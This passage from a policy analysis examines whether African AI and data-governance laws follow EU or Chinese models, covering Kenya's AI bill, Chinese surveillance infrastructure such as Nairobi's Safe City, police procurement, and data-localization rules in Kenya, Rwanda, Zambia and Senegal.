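Yilma and Mutung'u criticize the trend toward following the EU, though they don't call its approach bad in itself. They argue that the approach depends on well-funded regulators and people who know their rights. Many African countries already struggle to enforce their data protection laws, they argue, so another layer of legislation might go unenforced too. They would rather governments start with how companies and public agencies use AI in Africa, who controls the data, and who is harmed when a system makes a mistake.

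### Registration and approval

A duty to register AI systems could reflect Chinese or EU influence. China has filing rules for algorithms and generative AI, and the EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems. The reasons for registering differ, since China's duty applies to services that could sway public opinion and the EU's depends on risks to people's health, safety and rights.

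Kenya's bill is closer to the EU on this point. The law firm Bowmans describes the proposed Commissioner as an independent body that would keep a public register of high-risk systems. China's regulator, by contrast, is also a Communist Party office. The bill's high-risk uses include credit scoring and health diagnostics, which have little to do with controlling public opinion.

TechCabal's *Kenya moves to criminalise unapproved "high-risk" AI deployment* (2026) quotes a draft clause under which developing or operating a high-risk system without official approval could bring a fine of 5 million shillings (about $38,000) or three years in prison. The EU's AI Act lets most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so the Kenyan clause gives the state more control. That control may not have come from China, since Okolo and Raji note that a 2023 proposal from the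 Robotics Society of Kenya already included licenses for AI and robotics.

If Nigeria required foreign AI systems to be registered and approved, the rule would be harder to classify as following the EU or China. Both the AI Act and China's filing rules cover domestic companies, so a duty only for foreign ones would not simply copy either. It would still resemble Chinese practice if a security or information agency reviewed political content, or the EU's if systems were tested for safety and discrimination.

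Like the bill that would make social media companies open local offices, a requirement that looked Chinese could still have Nigerian origins. An approval rule would also fit the Beijing effect as Erie and Streinz describe it, but only evidence about the drafters' contacts or reasons could show Chinese influence.

### China's diplomacy and what African states have signed

China's diplomatic offer is more about access to AI than about what domestic laws should say. In 2024, China led a UN General Assembly resolution on international cooperation to build AI capacity, and the United States led another on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. Okolo notes that both urge richer countries to help poorer ones develop AI, and that neither is legally binding. African governments that supported China's resolution did not commit to algorithm filing or censorship by doing so.

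African leaders have signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, and the Africa Declaration on AI, none of which is binding. China and the EU both signed the first two, so African signatures on them don't show a preference for one over the other. The Africa Declaration sets out a common vision for the continent's AI development.

Western governments have put more effort into writing rules. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, the UK, Canada, the United States and other partners pledged £80 million for AI development, mainly in sub-Saharan Africa, partly to help at least ten countries draft AI laws. Okolo contrasts this emphasis on research and governance with China's spending on data centers and networks. This difference could explain why African drafts look European even where Chinese companies supply the technology. But Okolo found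 few updates on the program since the summit, so the pledge doesn't show that any country received help with a bill.

*Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa* (Okolo, Abiero and Musoni, November 2026) maps these outside influences, including the Brussels effect, the reach of the GDPR and the AI Act beyond Europe, rivalry between the United States and China, and the international AI summits. The list extends beyond the EU and Chinese legal models, and several of these influences could affect a government without leaving distinctive wording in its laws.

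### Whether the AI Act still has the same pull

The AI Act can affect African companies even if their own governments never copy it. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) gives the example of a credit score produced in Lagos or Nairobi and used by a European lender, in which case the Act may apply directly. A company outside the Act's scope may still have to show European customers how it tests its systems, because those customers write the requirements into contracts. The study works through legal scenarios in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, so it shows how companies could be affected but not how many have changed their practices.

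The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to December 2027, so African companies have longer to prepare.

*Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) argues that the EU's regulatory influence is less apparent for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media. *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, from ECDPM, a European think tank on relations with Africa, observes that the EU is itself reassessing this influence, and recommends that African governments set their own priorities and adapt only the European rules that suit them.

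So far the changes have not visibly reduced the Act's appeal to African drafters. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, and three months later Kenya published a bill with the Act's four risk tiers. Kenya's Senate committee turned against the bill after the EU had approved the delay, but the reported reasons were penalties, compliance costs and the lack of a national policy, which don't show that the committee was reacting to the EU.

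## Whether Chinese infrastructure brings Chinese rules

Many African governments with European-style data laws have also bought cameras, data centers and networks from Chinese companies. If China's influence comes mainly through this equipment, as the Beijing effect implies, comparing legal texts would miss most of it.

### How much Chinese companies have built

Sixteen African governments use Huawei surveillance technology in their everyday operations, according to *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* (Jili, 2025). Jili does not list the countries or give a source for the count. An earlier DFRLab paper by Jili, *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), put the number at about 22 states, but that figure covers contracts with any Chinese supplier.

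Two other lists are shorter. *China's Smart Cities in Africa*, from the American think tank CSIS, names nine countries with Chinese-backed surveillance systems. A March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research center, found Chinese suppliers in all 11 countries it covered, according to Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa*. The law firm CMS's *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026) names the 11. Together the two lists cover 16 countries, as many as Jili's, but this may be a coincidence because neither list is limited to Huawei. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) puts spending by the 11 governments at more than $2 billion, including more than $470 million by Nigeria.

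CSIS's *Huawei's Global Cloud Strategy* identified 70 deals in 41 countries for data storage and online government services, signed between Huawei and foreign governments or state-owned companies up to April 2021. About 25 of the deals (36%) were in Sub-Saharan Africa.

The figure is more than five years old and includes deals that had only been announced. Some completed projects saw little use, and state data centers in Ghana and Tanzania, for example, failed to attract enough customers. But CSIS thought the true number of deals was probably higher, because some contracts never become public.

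### What Nairobi's Safe City installed

In 2013 al-Shabaab militants killed 67 people at a Nairobi shopping center. That attack and others led Kenya's government to work with Huawei and Safaricom, the country's largest telecom company, on a Safe City project. The news site Domino Theory lists Huawei's part as 116 mobile base stations, 7,000 handheld terminals, 1,800 high-definition cameras, 200 traffic surveillance systems, two data centers and a command center. The cameras send live video to the national police headquarters, where officers can watch the city center and dispatch help, according to the Africa-China Reporting Project.

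It is unclear whether the system reduced crime. Huawei said that crime fell by 46% between 2014 and 2015 in the areas its technology covered. According to *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 4 of 6)* by Jili (2022), police reports show a much smaller fall in Nairobi, and reported crime rose there and in Mombasa in 2017 and 2018. The government is still expanding surveillance. In June 2026 it announced plans for command centers and more cameras in Nairobi and five other towns, as Ngugi (2026) reports in *Big Brother is Watching as Kenya Joins the CCTV Surveillance Club*.

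Kenya has also bought from suppliers other than Huawei, not all of them Chinese. Jili found facial recognition from the Chinese company Hikvision in central Nairobi and, at Mombasa airport, a system from Japan's NEC that a Japanese-funded project helped to install.

### Push and pull factors

Erie and Streinz attribute China's influence to "push" factors from China and "pull" factors in the countries that buy its technology. The push comes from Chinese companies expanding abroad and from China's promotion of data sovereignty in international bodies. China has also signed agreements on digital networks, including one with Ethiopia, the five countries then in the East African Community and a UN agency, but these agreements do not prescribe how a country should govern data. The pull, which they consider more important, comes from governments that want affordable networks, economic growth and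 more control over data.

Their mechanism, in outline, starts when a government that wants better policing or internet access hires a Chinese company. The new system gives officials access to much more data, often before the country has laws to limit its use. Officials then develop their own practices, which may resemble China's because both governments put security first. The country also depends on a supplier that the Chinese state can pressure.

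Erie and Streinz draw on laws, policy documents, industry reports and interviews they carried out in Pakistan between 2017 and 2020, so their fieldwork is not evidence about Africa. In Lahore, Huawei designed and installed about 10,000 cameras. The military and intelligence services later used Safe City networks intended for police and traffic control, and a lawyer said the local Safe City authority was removing online material without the legal power to do so.

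Erie and Streinz found that the Pakistani and Chinese governments had similar priorities, and that Chinese equipment made it easier to act on them. Even there, they did not find that China had imposed its model. Censorship also did not depend on Chinese suppliers. When Pakistan sought a national internet filter in 2012, activists persuaded five leading technology companies not to supply it, but a Canadian company eventually provided a modified version.

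Pakistan also had no data protection law at the time of the study, whereas most African countries now have one. Such a law could leave officials and suppliers less room to set the rules in practice, if regulators enforce it against the state. The mechanism Erie and Streinz describe could operate in Africa, but their fieldwork cannot show that it does.

### The skeptics' argument

In *China and African Sovereignty*, which The Diplomat published on 2 April 2026, Zenel Garcia and Alex Marino of the U.S. Army War College argue that Chinese infrastructure mostly does not bring Chinese rules. They accept that the infrastructure is widespread and cite CSIS's cloud figure, rounding it up to "more than 70" deals. But they point out that Kenya modelled its data protection law largely on the GDPR, and that data localization rules in Kenya, Rwanda and Zambia apply to both Chinese and Western companies.

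The first premise is sound, although contracts are an imperfect measure of how much equipment is in use. The second is well supported for data protection statutes, including Kenya's, but less so for data localization, which the GDPR does not generally require.

The conclusion also assumes that these statutes govern what officials do with the equipment, a premise Garcia and Marino don't defend. Some evidence for this premise comes from Kenya. According to Jili (2022), in *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 5 of 6)*, the High Court paused a national digital ID program that had collected the fingerprints and facial photographs of almost 40 million people. The court found too few safeguards and ordered a data protection impact assessment, a requirement that Kenya's Act shares with the GDPR.

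But that case was about an ID database, and Jili found no clear rules on how Kenya would use facial recognition. Jili also noted that some Kenyans distrusted the data protection commissioner because the office came under a government ministry. According to ADF Magazine, a publication of the US military's Africa Command, the Institute of Development Studies' survey found that none of the 11 countries it covered gave citizens an adequate remedy for errors or abuse in smart surveillance. A government can therefore have a European-style law and still use its cameras with few legal limits.

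Garcia and Marino also argue that African governments have bargaining power because they can play suppliers off against one another. Kenya's mix of suppliers gives this some support, but the article doesn't describe a government changing a contract's terms this way. Financing may limit the choice of supplier. CSIS could identify the funding source for only some of Huawei's cloud deals, but in nearly all of those it was Chinese. In Zambia, Chinese companies with loans from state banks have built much of the major digital infrastructure over nearly two decades, according to a brief from the research project Megatrends Afrika (2026). Garcia and Marino accept that countries facing civil war or insurgency have less power to impose conditions on suppliers.

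Their final objection is that analysts confuse what China wants with what happens in Africa. This is a fair criticism of studies that infer influence from Chinese strategy documents. But a government could become dependent on a Chinese supplier even if nobody in Beijing had planned it.

Jili (2026) argues in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* that the EU shapes Africa's formal legal standards, while American and Chinese companies govern in practice through the platforms and infrastructure they control. American influence is also large because US companies dominate the apps and operating systems that Africans use.

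### Police training and procurement

Police training could pass on Chinese methods without changing any law. In 2018 a delegation of South African parliamentarians toured Shanghai's public security bureaus to learn about digital policing. Botswana signed a law enforcement cooperation agreement with China in 2021, after buying Huawei's Safe City technology. Jili reports both cases, but neither shows what the visitors or officers later did differently.

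An audit in Kenya shows why a training trip is poor evidence of influence. In 2012, before the Safe City project, the government hired another Chinese company, Nanjing Les Information Technology, to install cameras in central Nairobi for about $3.8 million. The government sent senior staff to China to learn to run the system, but the auditor-general found that they spent the visit inspecting parts and did not learn how to operate it. Most of the cameras in the business district stopped working within months.

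The same audit does point to dependence on the supplier. The control room's manual was in Chinese, the police could not operate the room themselves, and the contractor handled the upkeep. A company in that position can influence how a system works and who can access it, without teaching anyone Chinese rules.

Loans give Chinese suppliers another advantage. The Institute of Development Studies reports that Chinese banks offer African governments large loans to buy surveillance packages from companies such as Huawei and ZTE. It found that Ghana, Morocco and Zambia had each spent more than $250 million. The loans help explain why governments buy Chinese systems, but they are not evidence that the lender decides whom the police may watch. The contracts might show whether it does, but Jili notes that most African governments disclose little about these purchases, even where their own laws require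 transparency.

### Surveillance of opponents and cybercrime laws

Governments have often used these systems against political opponents, peaceful protesters and human rights activists, according to the Institute of Development Studies. In Uganda, the Kampala police bought facial recognition from Huawei in 2019, officially to fight crime. Opposition leaders say the government uses such tools to monitor and target them.

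A government that wants to watch its opponents doesn't need to learn the idea from China, even if its surveillance looks like Chinese practice. A Huawei executive in Kenya said the company installs and maintains the technology, while the police operate it under their own policies and national law. Jili objects that this account puts all the responsibility on the police and ignores what the sale made possible. These points can both be true, since a supplier can make surveillance much easier without supplying the rules for it.

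Other analysts look for Chinese influence in laws on cybercrime and the media. In 2018 Freedom House, an American organization that rates political freedom, noted that Chinese companies and officials had become more active in Africa before Uganda and Tanzania passed restrictive laws of this kind. That order of events doesn't show that either country copied a Chinese provision, because both governments could have wanted more control for their own reasons.

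A statement from someone involved in making the laws would be better evidence. Erie and Streinz found one in Pakistan, where a court suggested in a 2012 judgment that the government look to legislation in other Islamic countries and in China when blocking blasphemous material online. A similar statement by a Ugandan or Tanzanian minister would strengthen Freedom House's case considerably.

### African demand

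Jili responds to claims that China exports authoritarian rule by arguing that African governments seek out the technology themselves. The 2023 paper for DFRLab compares Kenya, Uganda and South Africa, using interviews in Nairobi, audits and earlier research. Kenya's government was responding largely to terrorism, while Uganda and South Africa cited crime. All three also wanted to fill gaps in their digital infrastructure. Officials in these and other countries approached Chinese companies, which adapted to what the governments wanted.

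Officials have reason to give respectable motives for buying surveillance equipment, so their explanations are not conclusive. Jili also doesn't attribute the purchases to demand alone, since loans from China's Export-Import Bank made the systems affordable. A second article in The Diplomat, *What Critics Get Wrong About China's Digital Silk Road* (2026), similarly argues that the Chinese program thrives largely because recipient governments find it attractive.

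Data on the buyers' political systems are ambiguous. CSIS found that 77% of Huawei's cloud deals were in countries that Freedom House rates "partly free" or "not free". That doesn't show that authoritarian governments prefer Chinese suppliers, because many of the countries that most need data centers have those ratings. Jili cites research finding that a country's type of government poorly predicts whether it buys Chinese surveillance technology.

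This evidence counts against the idea that China imposes a model on passive governments, but much less against Erie and Streinz's theory, which already gives greater weight to demand from host governments.

### Data localization as a test

Data localization is a useful test because it has a precedent in China's Cybersecurity Law. In 2021, Senegal decided to move government data from foreign servers to a national data center that Huawei had helped build. Kenya, Rwanda and Zambia have localization provisions in law.

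| Country | Requirement | Possible sign of Chinese influence | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal | Government data moves to a national center | Huawei helped to build the center | The state wanted its data off foreign servers |
| Kenya | A minister may order certain processing to take place in Kenya | China's law came three years earlier | Most of the Act follows the GDPR |
| Rwanda | Companies store data in Rwanda unless the regulator authorizes otherwise | China also reviews data exports | Prior authorization is an older European practice too |
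| Zambia | Certain data must stay in the country | Chinese companies dominate the digital sector | The rule binds those companies as well |

Garcia and Marino emphasize that the rules in Kenya, Rwanda and Zambia apply equally to Chinese and Western companies. This suggests that the governments did not write them to favor Chinese suppliers. China could still have influenced the rules, however, because its own localization rules also bind Chinese companies.

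Rules that apply equally to all companies can still benefit some more than others. A company that must keep data in the country needs a data center there, and Huawei sells data centers, often with Chinese financing. Localization rules could therefore bring Huawei business even if no legislator intended this. American cloud companies could also gain if they built locally, so the effect would depend on who invests.

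The general idea of data sovereignty is not distinctively Chinese either. Erie and Streinz point out that Native American tribes, European city projects and Indian policymakers all use the term, with different meanings. Garcia and Marino see the African rules as part of a strategy for economic development. A government may also want its police and courts to have access to the data.

Senegal is the clearest case of both influences. Its decision covered the state's own records, not private companies. The wish to bring those records home is easy to explain without China, but a Chinese company helped make it possible. For Kenya, Rwanda and Zambia, the domestic explanation has more support, because nobody has produced drafting records or distinctive wording that point to a Chinese source.

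Storing data within a country doesn't determine who can access it. Erie and Streinz call data sovereignty "illusory" for most developing countries, because companies under Chinese state influence may run the systems that hold the data. This is a serious risk, but the evidence that China has exploited it in Africa is limited. CSIS mentions reports that Chinese hackers took data and video footage from the African Union's headquarters. In 2023 Jili found no empirical evidence from Kenya, South Africa or Uganda that Chinese authorities had worked with Hikvision to steal data, and said similar allegations against Huawei remained unproven.
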